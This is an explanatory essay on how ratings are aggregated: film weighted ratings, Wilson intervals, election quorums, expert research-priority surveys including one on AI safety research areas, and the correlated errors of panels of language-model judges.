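The film with ten votes ranks above the one with 10,000 until m reaches about 10. Beyond that, m mostly determines how much weight a film's popularity gets relative to how well liked it is. A film with a million votes averaging 7.8 ranks below the one with 10,000 votes averaging 8.1 if m is 1,000, but above it if m is 25,000.

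We can also write the formula as

weighted rating − C = (R − C) × v ÷ (v + m).

When m is 0, the formula ranks films by their mean rating. When m is very large, v + m is almost the same for every film, so the formula ranks them by v(R − C), the total of their points above C. If C is 0, that is the ordinary total, so the mean and the total are the two ends of one family of rules. C also affects the ranking. With m at 25,000, the film with 100,000 votes would beat the one with 10,000 if C were below about 5.6.

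### What IMDb does

IMDb used to publish this formula for its list of the 250 top-rated films. *imdb top*, a GitHub project, preserves the old explanation. In it, IMDb called the result a "true 'Bayesian estimate'" and set m, the minimum number of votes for the list, at 25,000. C was the mean vote across the whole report.

IMDb's *Top 250 movies* page now lists only the inputs to the ranking, which are the number of ratings and the value of the ratings from regular users. A film still needs ratings from at least 25,000 users, so of the three invented films, only the one with 100,000 votes would be eligible. IMDb keeps its definition of a regular user secret, and we don't know whether m is still 25,000.

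The old formula would make little difference to the ratings of famous films. *Seven Samurai* had 384,000 votes and a rating of 8.6 on that page. With C at 7, the formula would lower that rating by 0.1.

The rating on each film's page comes from a separate calculation, which is also secret. In *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, Follows examined more than 85 million votes on 73,000 films and found that the official score was below the plain mean for almost four in five. He suspects that nearly every film has some people, such as its cast and crew, who vote 10 to push it up. A filmmaker who posts on IMDb's forum as VaDirector left out every 8, 9 and 10 when averaging a film's votes, and the mean was still above the published 4.1. The adjustment can also raise a score, as it did for *The Goat Life*, which had a plain mean of 5.7 and an official score of 7.1.

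Secrecy makes the rating harder to manipulate, but it also prevents outsiders from checking it or telling whether a large m is meant to deal with chance or with organised voting. A large m makes more sense against organised voting, because a few hundred fans can easily coordinate, whereas chance is a small problem after a few hundred votes.

Even an m of 25,000 does little to offset a big voting campaign. Follows reports that the miniseries *Queen Cleopatra* has a score of 1.2 from 88,000 votes, 93.7% of them 1s. Its director, Tina Gharavi, describes a coordinated hate campaign over the casting of a Black Cleopatra. If 1.2 were the plain mean, adding 25,000 imaginary 7s would raise it only to about 2.5.

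### Ranking by the lower end of an interval

Another way to handle films with few votes is to rank them by the lowest score that is still plausible given the votes. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, popularised this for sites where people vote up or down. He used the *Wilson interval*, which the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. Suppose a fraction p of an item's n votes are positive. The interval contains every true fraction q that is close enough to p for chance to explain the difference:

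|p − q| ≤ z√(q(1 − q)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for the smallest such q gives the lower end:

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The table applies it to Miller's four examples.

| Up votes | Down votes | Up minus down | Share positive | Lower end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% | 56.9% |
| 5,500 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 55% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 34.2% |
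| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 94.6% |

Ranking by up minus down can put an item with 55% positive votes above one with 60%, if the first has many more votes. Ranking by the share of positive votes puts two out of two above 100 out of 101. Ranking by the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval puts both pairs in the order most people would want. This method also includes some shrinkage, because the middle of the interval is the share of positive votes after adding about four imaginary votes, half of them positive.

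*Ranking Items With Star Ratings* (Miller, 2014) adds one imaginary vote at each level of the scale and then subtracts 1.65 standard errors from the mean. Suppose the ten votes averaging 9.2 were four 10s, four 9s and two 8s, and the votes on each of the other two films had a standard deviation of 2. The resulting scores are about 6.3 for the film with ten votes, 8.1 for the one with 10,000 and 6.5 for the one with 100,000. The film with 10,000 votes ranks first, as it does under the weighted rating, but the film with ten votes comes last instead of second.

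The ten voters agree so closely that, without the imaginary votes, their mean minus 1.65 standard errors would be about 8.8, and their film would win. An interval assumes that the voters are a fair sample, so ten friends who all love a film look like precise evidence.

Shrinkage gives a film with no votes a score of 7, ranking it above the film with 100,000 votes, while Miller's lower end gives it about 4.1. A site that wants to avoid recommending bad films would prefer the lower end, and one that wants to give new films a chance might prefer shrinkage.

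Unlike the 95% interval, the method in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) requires a site to state how cautious it wants to be. Suppose ranking an item too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low by the same amount. Raising its score slightly then does L units of harm if its true value is below the score and 1 unit of good if it is above. These balance when the true value has a 1/(1 + L) chance of being below the score. Miller suggests L = 5, which makes that chance one in six. If the site starts by treating every fraction of up votes as equally likely, two up votes out of two give a score of 55%, and 100 out of 101 give 97%.

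The kind of interval can matter in close cases. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) compares two shoes, of which the one with fewer ratings has a slightly higher mean. One standard method gives an interval of 4.34 to 4.60 for that shoe and 4.13 to 4.36 for the other. The intervals overlap, so the ratings may not be enough to show which shoe is better, but a ranking by lower ends still puts one first. For the same precision, the paper's own bounds need about a quarter as many ratings as one older method in small samples, and about a third as many as another in large ones.

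### Blank ballots

Elections by summed scores have the same problem if voters can leave candidates blank. A total hurts little-known candidates, and a mean of the scores given lets a "dark horse" win. Under the mean, a write-in candidate with a single vote of 10 beats a candidate who averages 9.9 from a million voters.

*Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system*, an online discussion that Shentrup (2015) began, covers several remedies. One participant, Andy Jennings, compared six rules and liked the plain total best. Of the six, only the plain total guaranteed that an extra voter who prefers A to B can't change the winner from A to B.

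A *hard quorum* disqualifies any candidate whom too few voters have scored, and it can fail this test badly. Suppose 99 voters give A an average of 7, and 49 of them give B an average of 9. If a candidate needs scores from at least half the voters, B is disqualified and A wins. Then one more voter gives A a 10 and B a 0. That 0 means B has scores from 50 of the 100 voters, so B qualifies and wins by 8.82 to 7.03.

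Electowiki describes a gentler rule that divides each candidate's total by the number of voters who scored that candidate or by a simple majority of all voters, whichever is larger. In effect, blanks count as 0 until the candidate has scores from a majority. If only one of 100 voters scores a candidate, and gives a 10, the candidate gets 10 ÷ 51, or about 0.2. A 0 can't help the candidate who receives it, because it adds nothing to the total and can't make the divisor smaller.

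Smaller paradoxes remain. Suppose all 100 voters rate A, with an average of 3.8, and 20 of them rate B, with an average of 9.5. A wins by 3.80 to 3.73. If another voter then gives A a 10 and B a 9, B wins by 3.90 to 3.86, because the 9 adds to B's total without increasing B's divisor.

A *soft quorum* adds a fixed number of 0s to every candidate's scores and takes the mean. It is the film formula with C set to 0, and the number of added votes can decide the winner. Warren Smith, another participant, imagined letting the candidates choose that number by taking the median of their suggestions. With two major candidates and three minor ones, the minor candidates would all ask for no added votes, so the median would be zero and the candidates would be ranked by plain mean. With two major candidates and one minor one, the major candidates would ask for as many added votes as possible, and the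 ranking would be by plain total.

Jennings and Smith disagreed about how much protection is needed. Smith thought a plain mean would work in large elections because many voters give unknown candidates a 0 anyway. Jennings replied that this doesn't help with write-in candidates, whom most voters never see on the ballot. Both rejected Wilson's interval for elections. Smith objected that it treats voters as independent coin tosses, whereas the danger is an organised group of voters.

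The argument for the mean is that voters may want to leave a decision to people who know more. In one version from the discussion, a candidate with an average of 10 from 90% of voters should beat one with 8.5 from everyone. But the first candidate also has the higher total, 900 points to 850 if there are 100 voters. If only 80% had scored the first candidate, the two rules would produce different winners, and it would be less obvious that the mean is right.

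### A mean that reverses when groups are pooled

More votes don't help if different kinds of people rate different films. Suppose horror fans and other viewers rate two films:

| | Horror fans | Other viewers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film A | 9 (10 raters) | 4 (90 raters) | 4.5 |
| Film B | 8 (90 raters) | 3 (10 raters) | 7.5 |

Both groups prefer A by a point, yet B leads by three points overall. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because each film's overall mean weights a group by the number of ratings it gave that film, and B got most of its ratings from the generous group. If both groups counted equally, A would win by 6.5 to 5.5.

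Weighted ratings and intervals can't fix this, since both films have 100 votes. Totals don't reverse in the same way, because the two groups' totals favour different films, B among fans and A among other viewers. But B still has the higher overall total, 750 to 450.

Whether A or B should rank higher depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a film to watch should pick A, whichever group they belong to. The additive model from peer review would also rank A higher, because it would treat the five-point gap between the groups as a difference in severity. But a site that wants to show which film pleased its actual audience more could reasonably rank B first.

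Real audiences are also unbalanced by sex and age. Follows found that men had cast 81.7% of IMDb's votes up to the end of 2015, and people aged 30 to 44 had cast 45%. IMDb no longer publishes these figures, so outsiders can't check whether a film that is rated higher overall is also rated higher within each sex or age group.

### Raters choose what to rate

A total treats people who didn't vote as if they had given a 0. A mean treats them as if they would have scored like the people who voted. A weighted rating assumes that m of them would have given an average score.

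The best evidence about how people would rate items they haven't chosen to rate comes from music. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio in 2006. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and the researchers compared these scores with the ones the same people had already given to songs they chose themselves. In the main analysis of 5,400 people, random songs got many times fewer 4s and 5s out of 5 than chosen ones.

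A change of mind doesn't explain this, because in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both times, and the two scores agreed well. People had mostly heard and rated songs they liked, partly because their ratings also determined what the station played. The participants were volunteers, but that matters less here than in a survey because the comparison is within the same group of people.

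Exposure is only part of the explanation, because people also choose whether to rate what they have heard. Among participants, 64.85% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The share who said they rated songs "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes the same pattern in online reviews, where people with extreme experiences are more likely to respond.

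Listeners who feel neutral about a song mostly don't rate it, and this can change a ranking. Suppose 45% of listeners love one song (5), 35% are neutral (3) and 20% hate it (1), so its true mean is 3.5. For another song, 60% like it (4) and 40% are neutral, so its true mean is 3.6. If we use the "very often" shares as the chances that people rate (73% for songs they like), the first song's observed mean is 3.76 and the second's is 3.75. The first song moves ahead because fewer of its listeners are neutral.

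The number of ratings is some evidence of a film's quality. According to *What ratings do people give films?*, the films with over a million votes all have high averages, and no film has many votes and a very low rating. *Batman & Robin*, with over 250,000 votes and an average of 3.7, is unusual. Good films may attract more viewers, and people may be better at avoiding well-known films they would dislike. Miller suggests using silence as evidence by dividing the number of positive ratings by the number of people who viewed or bought the item. This is much fairer to little-known films than a plain total, but it requires data that only the site has.

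Self-selection also complicates any correction for generous raters. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) analysed 4.7 million Yelp restaurant reviews. Among users with at least five ratings, it compared the harshest quarter, whose averages were below 3.38 stars, with the most generous quarter, whose averages were above 4.33. The harsh group gave each star rating about equally often, while the generous group gave mostly 5s. In rankings of 3,146 restaurants based on 20 ratings each from one group or the other, the harsh group's ratings were better at identifying restaurants with a Yelp score of 4.5.

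One reason may be that a user who gives mostly 5s barely distinguishes between restaurants. But the score the test tried to predict was the average of everyone's ratings, including both groups', which weakens the result. A user with a high average may also be good at choosing restaurants, which is the same batch problem that arises in peer review. Stoikov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a restaurant's true quality.

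### Personal scales and the 2024 result

Adding raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem of personal scales either. Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, proves that the plain mean can be *inconsistent*, meaning it settles on the wrong value no matter how many people rate each item.

The mean can fail if raters use different scales and some also disagree about the order of the films. This result depends on both conditions. If raters agree on the order, the mean is consistent even when their scales differ, provided that a film's quality is defined on the average of those scales.

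Suppose two films have true qualities of 6 and 4. Two-thirds of raters prefer the better film but use little of the scale, giving it 5.5 and the worse film 4.5. The other third prefer the worse film and use more of the scale, giving it 7 and the better film 3. The mean scores are 4.67 for the better film and 5.33 for the worse one, and adding a million raters in the same proportions won't change them.

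The failure doesn't always change the ranking. If a quarter of raters reverse the order and everyone's spread is the same, all the means move halfway towards the middle of the scale, but the films stay in the right order. In the example above, the order changes because the minority has four times the majority's spread. This is the effective weight problem with more raters.

Raban's alternative works in three steps:

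1. Find each score's position in the rater's own distribution, for example at the 80th percentile.
2. Replace it with the score at the 80th percentile of an average scale, which comes from averaging all the raters' scores at each percentile. Then take the mean of the replaced scores for each film.
3. Stretch the resulting means so that their distribution matches the average scale. This corrects the sizes of the gaps but not the order.

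A rater who usually gives 3 to 7 and a rater who gives only 9s and 10s may both give a film a 9. The method counts the first 9 as high praise and the second as faint praise.

Like other normalisations, this one involves a judgment about whose opinions count. Raban assumes that the right order is the one we get after equalising everyone's scale. If the minority in the example really cared four times as much, it was reasonable to rank the other film higher, as the plain mean did, just as in the election with 51 voters against 49.

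The proof for incomplete ratings also assumes that which items people rate doesn't depend on their personal scales and preferences, but the Yahoo study found that it does. Someone who watches only films they expect to love may give nothing but 9s and 10s, and the method would then treat their 9s as low ratings.

Raban tested the method on 46 million ratings from MyAnimeList, a site for Japanese animation, where over 300,000 users had scored more than 14,000 titles. The users' scales were similar in shape, with an agreement of 0.81 on a measure from 0 to 1, but their ratings agreed much less, at 0.18. The method moved titles by an average of about 11% of the list's length, compared with 33% for a random order.

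Users who had rated titles in the new top 50 gave them an average of 8.98, against 8.89 for the top 50 by plain mean. They scored 70% of the new list's titles at or above their own average, against 65% for the plain-mean list. But these users had chosen what to watch, so a list could do well by including titles that only fans try. Raban says a randomised trial would be more convincing. The two methods were almost equal in how often their ranking of two titles matched the majority of users who had rated both, at 85.5% for the plain mean and 85.2% for the new method.

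Even with perfect data, ratings on personal scales are an inefficient way to put many items in order. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies raters who each have an unknown threshold for calling an item good. The number of raters needed for a nearly perfect order grows at least with the square of the number of items, so doubling the list requires at least about four times as many raters. A rater's verdict separates two films only if the rater's threshold lies between them, and on a long list some neighbours are extremely close. Asking people which of two films is better avoids the threshold and, according to the same paper, takes far less data.

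## Expert surveys of research priorities: importance ratings with missing answers

In a survey of research priorities, the organisers send experts a long list of topics and tell them to skip the unfamiliar ones. Ratings are therefore missing because of the instructions, whereas on a film site they are missing because of what people choose to watch. The ranking then depends on how the organisers treat these gaps.

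### Two surveys

A widely used method for setting health research priorities comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). Governments, funders and UN agencies have used it in more than 130 exercises, according to *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024). The method's main developer explains the reasoning behind it in part IV of a series, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016). Expert panels had usually followed the Delphi method, in which experts discuss a question over several rounds until they agree. Rudan thought this let organisers and forceful participants sway the others, so CHNRI's experts score alone and a formula combines their answers.

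The experts judge each research question on five criteria:

- whether researchers could answer it ethically
- whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme
- whether health services could deliver the result
- how much disease it could prevent
- whether it would reach the most vulnerable people

Experts answer 1 for yes, 0 for no, and 0.5 if they know the subject but are undecided. They leave a blank if they don't know enough to answer. The average answer on each criterion is converted to a percentage, and the priority score is the mean of the five percentages.

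In *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, Yoshida, Martines and colleagues (2016) applied the method for the World Health Organization and the charity Save the Children. Of 600 invited experts, 91 scored a list of 205 questions, and each expert could give up to 1,025 answers. The top ten questions scored between 79% and 90%, and nine of them concerned better delivery of known treatments. The top question was whether simplified resuscitation training for health workers would reduce newborn deaths from lack of oxygen. The lowest-ranked question scored 47%.

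In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked 105 areas of technical research on making AI systems reliable and secure. Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and, for each area within them, rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25.

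| | Newborn health | AI reliability and security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 600 | 515 |
| Took part | 91 | 53 |
| Items | 205 questions | 105 areas |
| Answers | 1, 0.5, 0 or blank | 1 to 5, "don't know" or skip |
| Criteria | five | two |
| Final score | mean of five percentages | mean importance × mean tractability |
| Highest and lowest | 90% and 47% | 21.25 and 4.67 |

These are the six AI research areas with the highest promise, with the number of raters in brackets:

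| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
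| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Counting repeats, the 53 respondents rated 546 areas, or about five respondents per area. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement. This removed every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models, so those areas have no rank rather than a low one.

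### What a blank means

Suppose 50 experts can rate two topics, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 5. Forty rate A, with a mean of 3.8, and twenty rate B, with a mean of 4.5. The totals are 152 for A and 90 for B.

| Treatment of a blank | A | B | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as 0 | 152 ÷ 50 = 3.04 | 90 ÷ 50 = 1.80 | A |
| Counts as the midpoint, 3 | 182 ÷ 50 = 3.64 | 180 ÷ 50 = 3.60 | A |
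| Missing | 152 ÷ 40 = 3.80 | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.50 | B |

The organisers had told experts to skip topics they didn't know, but a total counts each blank as 0, which is even lower than a rating of 1. That could be right if experts had instead skipped topics they thought worthless.

Filling blanks with the midpoint counts ignorance as a neutral opinion. It pulls B down much more than A, because B has three times as many blanks. On the CHNRI scale, undecided experts answer 0.5 and uninformed ones leave a blank. Some organisers discourage 0.5 even from undecided experts. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* (2022) explains that such answers push all the scores towards the middle and make the ideas harder to tell apart.

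A mean leaves blanks out, which is the most natural way to treat "I don't know". But this assumes that experts who skipped a topic would have rated it like those who answered, which is doubtful if people who work on a topic tend to think it important.

If every blank stood for the same rating, B would come first whenever that rating was above 3.1. With no assumption about the blanks, A's mean among all 50 experts could be anywhere from 3.24 to 4.04, and B's anywhere from 2.40 to 4.80. The answers alone therefore can't determine which topic ranks first, though B has the better case if the experts who skipped a topic are at all like those who rated it. The shrinkage used for films would also keep B first unless it added more than 280 imaginary ratings of 3 to each topic.

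In the newborn exercise, the formula, as the article describes it, divides the sum of the answers by the total number of scorers. Taken literally, this counts a blank as 0. If 60 of the 91 experts answered on a criterion and all 60 said yes, the question would get 66%. More recent CHNRI exercises divide by the number of informed answers instead, which would give 100%. *Setting stakeholder-led research priorities for advancing Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights* (2025), on an exercise in Bangladesh, defends this because predictions improve when people who lack the knowledge can abstain.

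O'Brien and colleagues also left out "don't know" answers and skipped areas. Ranking by total importance would have put detecting hidden abilities first, with 70 points, and given 15 to forecasting new abilities, which actually ranked first. As with the films, the total mostly measures how many people gave a rating.

### The error of a mean and the error of a place

The mean avoids that problem but is unreliable when few people answer. If ratings of A and B have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors of their means are 1 ÷ √40 = 0.16 and 1 ÷ √20 = 0.22. The difference of 0.7 between the means has a standard error of 0.27, so the difference is probably not due to chance. This calculation accounts for chance in which experts answered, but not for differences between people who answer and people who skip.

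Detecting hidden abilities had the most ratings and the closest agreement of any area in the AI survey. The variances were 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability, so the standard errors of the two means are 0.15 and 0.11. Its promise score, the product of the two means, is 18.59, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the errors in the two means are independent. The 95% interval runs from about 17.0 to 20.2, which includes the scores of every area from 3rd to 16th place.

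When raters disagree about an area, its interval can cover most of the list. Twelve people rated research on building AI systems whose safety can be proved, and the variances of their ratings were 2.63 and 2.97. The area ranked 45th out of 76, but its interval runs from about 8.2 to 17.9, which includes every score from 11th place to 71st.

This calculation fails for the top-ranked area. All three of its importance ratings were 5s, so the variance and standard error are both 0, even though agreement among three people doesn't make the result certain. If one of them had given a 4, the area would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

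Areas with few raters are more likely to have extreme mean ratings, high or low. In the AI survey, the top two areas and the bottom three had three importance ratings each. The bottom three are all in the theory of deep learning category, so the same three people probably rated them. Those people may have been severe, or the topics may matter less for safety. We can't tell which from the ratings, as with peer reviewers who share no papers.

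Larger panels help, but the scores in a long list are close together. In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, 42 experts scored 163 ideas. The first idea scored 0.860 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.900) and the seventh scored 0.808 (0.750 to 0.856). From the top of the list to the median, neighbouring ideas were on average 0.0025 apart, and the first idea's interval is almost 40 times as wide as that gap.

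When the same experts score both ideas, overlapping intervals slightly exaggerate the uncertainty in the difference between them. A generous expert raises both scores, so the gap between them varies less than either score. To compare two neighbouring ideas properly, the organisers would need to calculate the gap for each expert who scored both, then find the standard error of the average gap.

Resampling shows how uncertain a whole ranked list is. A computer draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, and recalculates the ranking. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in part VI of the CHNRI series, did this 1,000 times for each of many panel sizes, using the newborn scores. They counted how many of the original top 20 questions reappeared in each new top 20.

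| Experts drawn | Typical number of the top 20 that reappeared |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

About two of the 20 would reappear by chance alone. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a stable list, though they concede that their standard of 15 out of 20 was arbitrary. A question near 20th place still has a good chance of dropping out if another, similar panel does the scoring, and adding experts from the same pool hardly changes this. The order of all 205 questions was much steadier, with a rank correlation of 0.95 at 45 experts, because good questions are easy to tell from poor ones.

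### Combining several criteria

CHNRI averages its criteria, while O'Brien and colleagues multiply importance by tractability because they think an area should do well on both. The choice can change the order. Work on controlling who can reach a model's inner workings had a mean importance of 4.75 and a mean tractability of 2.75, while research on better ways to learn people's preferences had means of 3.60 and 3.67. The first area has the higher average (3.75 to 3.63), but the second has the higher product (13.20 to 13.06). *Health research prioritization in Somalia* (2023) describes an exercise that averaged two similar criteria, importance and feasibility, each rated from 1 to 9.

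Multiplying also requires a true zero, which a scale of agreement doesn't have. If the AI survey had numbered its five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same responses would have put access control 48th instead of 44th.

There is also a choice between multiplying the two means and averaging each expert's own product. Suppose two experts rate the importance and tractability of two topics:

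| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product of the means | Mean of the products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13 |
| D | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 |

The mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance between the experts' importance and tractability ratings. The covariance is 4 for C and −4 for D.

If either expert could be right, the mean of the products is the better guide, because C has an even chance of being excellent while D is mediocre whoever is right. But experts who like a topic may rate it highly on everything. The covariance then comes from their enthusiasm, which affects the product of the means less. The product of the means can also use every answer. At most three of the four people who rated the tractability of forecasting new abilities also rated its importance, so the mean of the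 products would have lost at least one answer.

Organisers can also weight the criteria. In *Research prioritisation on prevention and management of preterm birth* (2023), an exercise with a special focus on Bangladesh, 76 experts rated the importance of the criteria from 1 to 5. Effectiveness and the reduction of disease got the highest average, 3.25, and equity the lowest, 2.70. Weights in proportion to these averages range only from 18% to 22%, compared with 20% each without weighting. For a research question that scored 90% on the two highest-rated criteria and 50% on the other three, weighting would raise the overall score by about one percentage point.

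A criterion's spread can affect a ranking more than its stated weight does, as the effective weights of school ratings showed. In the newborn exercise, the middle half of the questions scored between 68% and 83% on answerability and between 47% and 70% on equity. Equity therefore probably affected the ranking more, though each criterion had a weight of one fifth.

Some organisers rank areas separately on each criterion. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* gives one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness, and many of the most important areas are also among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues partly separate the criteria by including a table of areas that are important but hard to advance with $10 million, with access control at the top.

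### When one group outnumbers another

Most panels mix groups with different views, and summing their scores gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The newborn panel had 53 experts from rich countries and 38 from poorer ones. Experts from rich countries gave the typical question 57%, while those from poorer countries gave it 72%. The biggest differences were on equity (48% against 72%) and on how much disease the research could prevent (32% against 54%).

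Because of the blanks, that difference in severity doesn't cancel out of the ranking. A typical question that only experts from poorer countries felt able to score would gain 15 points over one that only the other group scored, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place.

The groups also ranked the questions differently, sharing only 8 of their top 20. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens take this as a sign of a real difference and a reason to recruit widely, but some of the disagreement must be due to chance. Their resampling compared each small panel with the full panel it came from, while these two lists come from separate people and both contain errors.

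The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, by Crocker, Moore and colleagues, reports that more than 150 of the Alliance's partnerships have published priorities. The Alliance's guidebook (James Lind Alliance, 2021) describes how to stop the larger group from deciding the result. People choose ten questions from a long list, and in some partnerships they also rank them, with 10 points for the first and 1 for the tenth. Organisers total the points separately for each group, rank the questions within each group by those totals, and then add up the scores for those ranks across groups.

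In this invented example, 90 clinicians and 10 patients each choose one question:

| Question | Clinicians' votes | Patients' votes | All votes | Clinicians' place score | Patients' place score | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50 | 1 | 51 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 30 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X wins on total votes, and Y wins when the groups count equally. Equal weighting deliberately gives each patient far more influence than each clinician, but it makes the result depend on the choices of ten people. Using each group's ranking also discards margins, so X's lead of 20 votes among clinicians counts as a lead of one place.

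Adding places can also favour questions that no group ranks highly. On a list of 114 questions, first place is worth 114 points and last place is worth 1. A question that patients put first and clinicians put last gets 115 points, while one that both groups put 57th gets 116.

The partnership on type 2 diabetes had 114 questions and more than 1,500 respondents. Its steering group decided not to combine the lists because patients and clinicians differed so much. Instead, it took the top ten from each group, which came to 23 questions after overlaps, and added one that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highly. A partnership on adult social work did something similar with three groups.

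Another option is to average the groups' scores instead of their ranks, which preserves the size of the gaps between items. *Setting a research agenda to advance maternal, newborn, and child health* (2023) describes an Ethiopian exercise with a large online survey and a smaller meeting. The organisers took a simple average of the two sets of priority scores, although the meeting had used four criteria and the survey only one.

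### Objections and replies

Few invited experts answer these surveys. In the newborn exercise 15% scored the questions, and in the AI survey about 10% took part. Part VI of the CHNRI series leaves unresolved whether non-response undermines the method's validity. Resampling can't settle this, because it draws only on people who replied. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional, describe the survey as one piece of evidence among many, and suggest paying respondents next time.

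Experts may also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous, but they argue that asking people to rate only areas they knew should make the bias more uniform across the list. This works if experts overrate every area by the same amount, which would leave the order almost unchanged. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, which O'Brien and colleagues call a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker if people were mostly rating their own work.

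A survey can rank only the items on its list, and respondents to the AI survey suggested 16 research directions that weren't on it. The statements used to rate the items also affect the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a $10 million, two-year test works against slow or expensive research, but say they wanted advice funders could use soon.

The James Lind Alliance advises partnerships against importance ratings because people rate nearly everything as important, which leaves tiny differences between questions. Choosing ten questions instead forces people to set priorities. The shortlist then goes to a workshop of 12 to 30 people, who discuss and rank it in small groups with neutral facilitators. The alliance admits that different people on a different day could reach another result, but thinks the benefit of hearing each other's experience outweighs this drawback. Rudan would see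 that discussion as a chance for some participants to sway others.

It's hard to say which approach chooses better research because, as Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens point out, opinions about future research have no correct answers to check against. They rely on evidence that groups beat individuals on questions of fact, and on the record of stock and prediction markets. But survey respondents, unlike investors, don't lose money when they are wrong. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, list the claim that CHNRI scoring is more reproducible than an unstructured panel as a hypothesis to test, and call for trials that apply different methods to the same problem. In response to the broader worry, Rudan says CHNRI was meant to give funders information about many ideas, much as a stock market gives investors information about companies, and not to tell them where to put their money. Funders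 can choose an idea from any place on the list.

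## Panels of language-model judges: scores whose errors are shared

Panels of language models are easier to study than panels that judge future research, whose opinions nobody can check against correct answers. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and developers now routinely use such models to score other models' writing, such as summaries, translations and answers to questions. Developers use the scores in benchmarks, as rewards in training and to choose which of several draft answers a user sees. Any one model may have odd habits, so developers often average the scores of several. People have already labelled many of the items, so researchers can calculate each model's error on each item and see whether the errors coincide.

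### What independence requires

Averaging relies on judges' errors being independent, meaning that knowing one judge's error doesn't help to predict another's. The models on a panel can fail this condition even though they usually score without seeing one another's scores and often come from different companies. For example, two models that learned from much the same text can both overrate long answers.

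Suppose n judges have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors is the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, which average rσ²:

nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².

Taking the mean divides this by n²:

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

A panel's *effective number* of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same error variance. It equals n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. This formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling and rearranges the one Arbuzov gives for correlated errors. Ten judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges.

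| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

When r is positive, we can think of each judge's error as a part shared by all the judges plus a part specific to that judge. Averaging over more judges shrinks the specific parts but not the shared part. On a complete panel, the shared part affects the ranking only if it differs between items.

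Even uncorrelated errors need not be independent. Suppose each of three judges is wrong half the time:

| Equally likely outcomes | Correlation of any pair | All three wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight combinations | 0 | 1 in 8 |
| Nobody wrong, or exactly two | 0 | never |
| Exactly one wrong, or all three | 0 | 1 in 4 |

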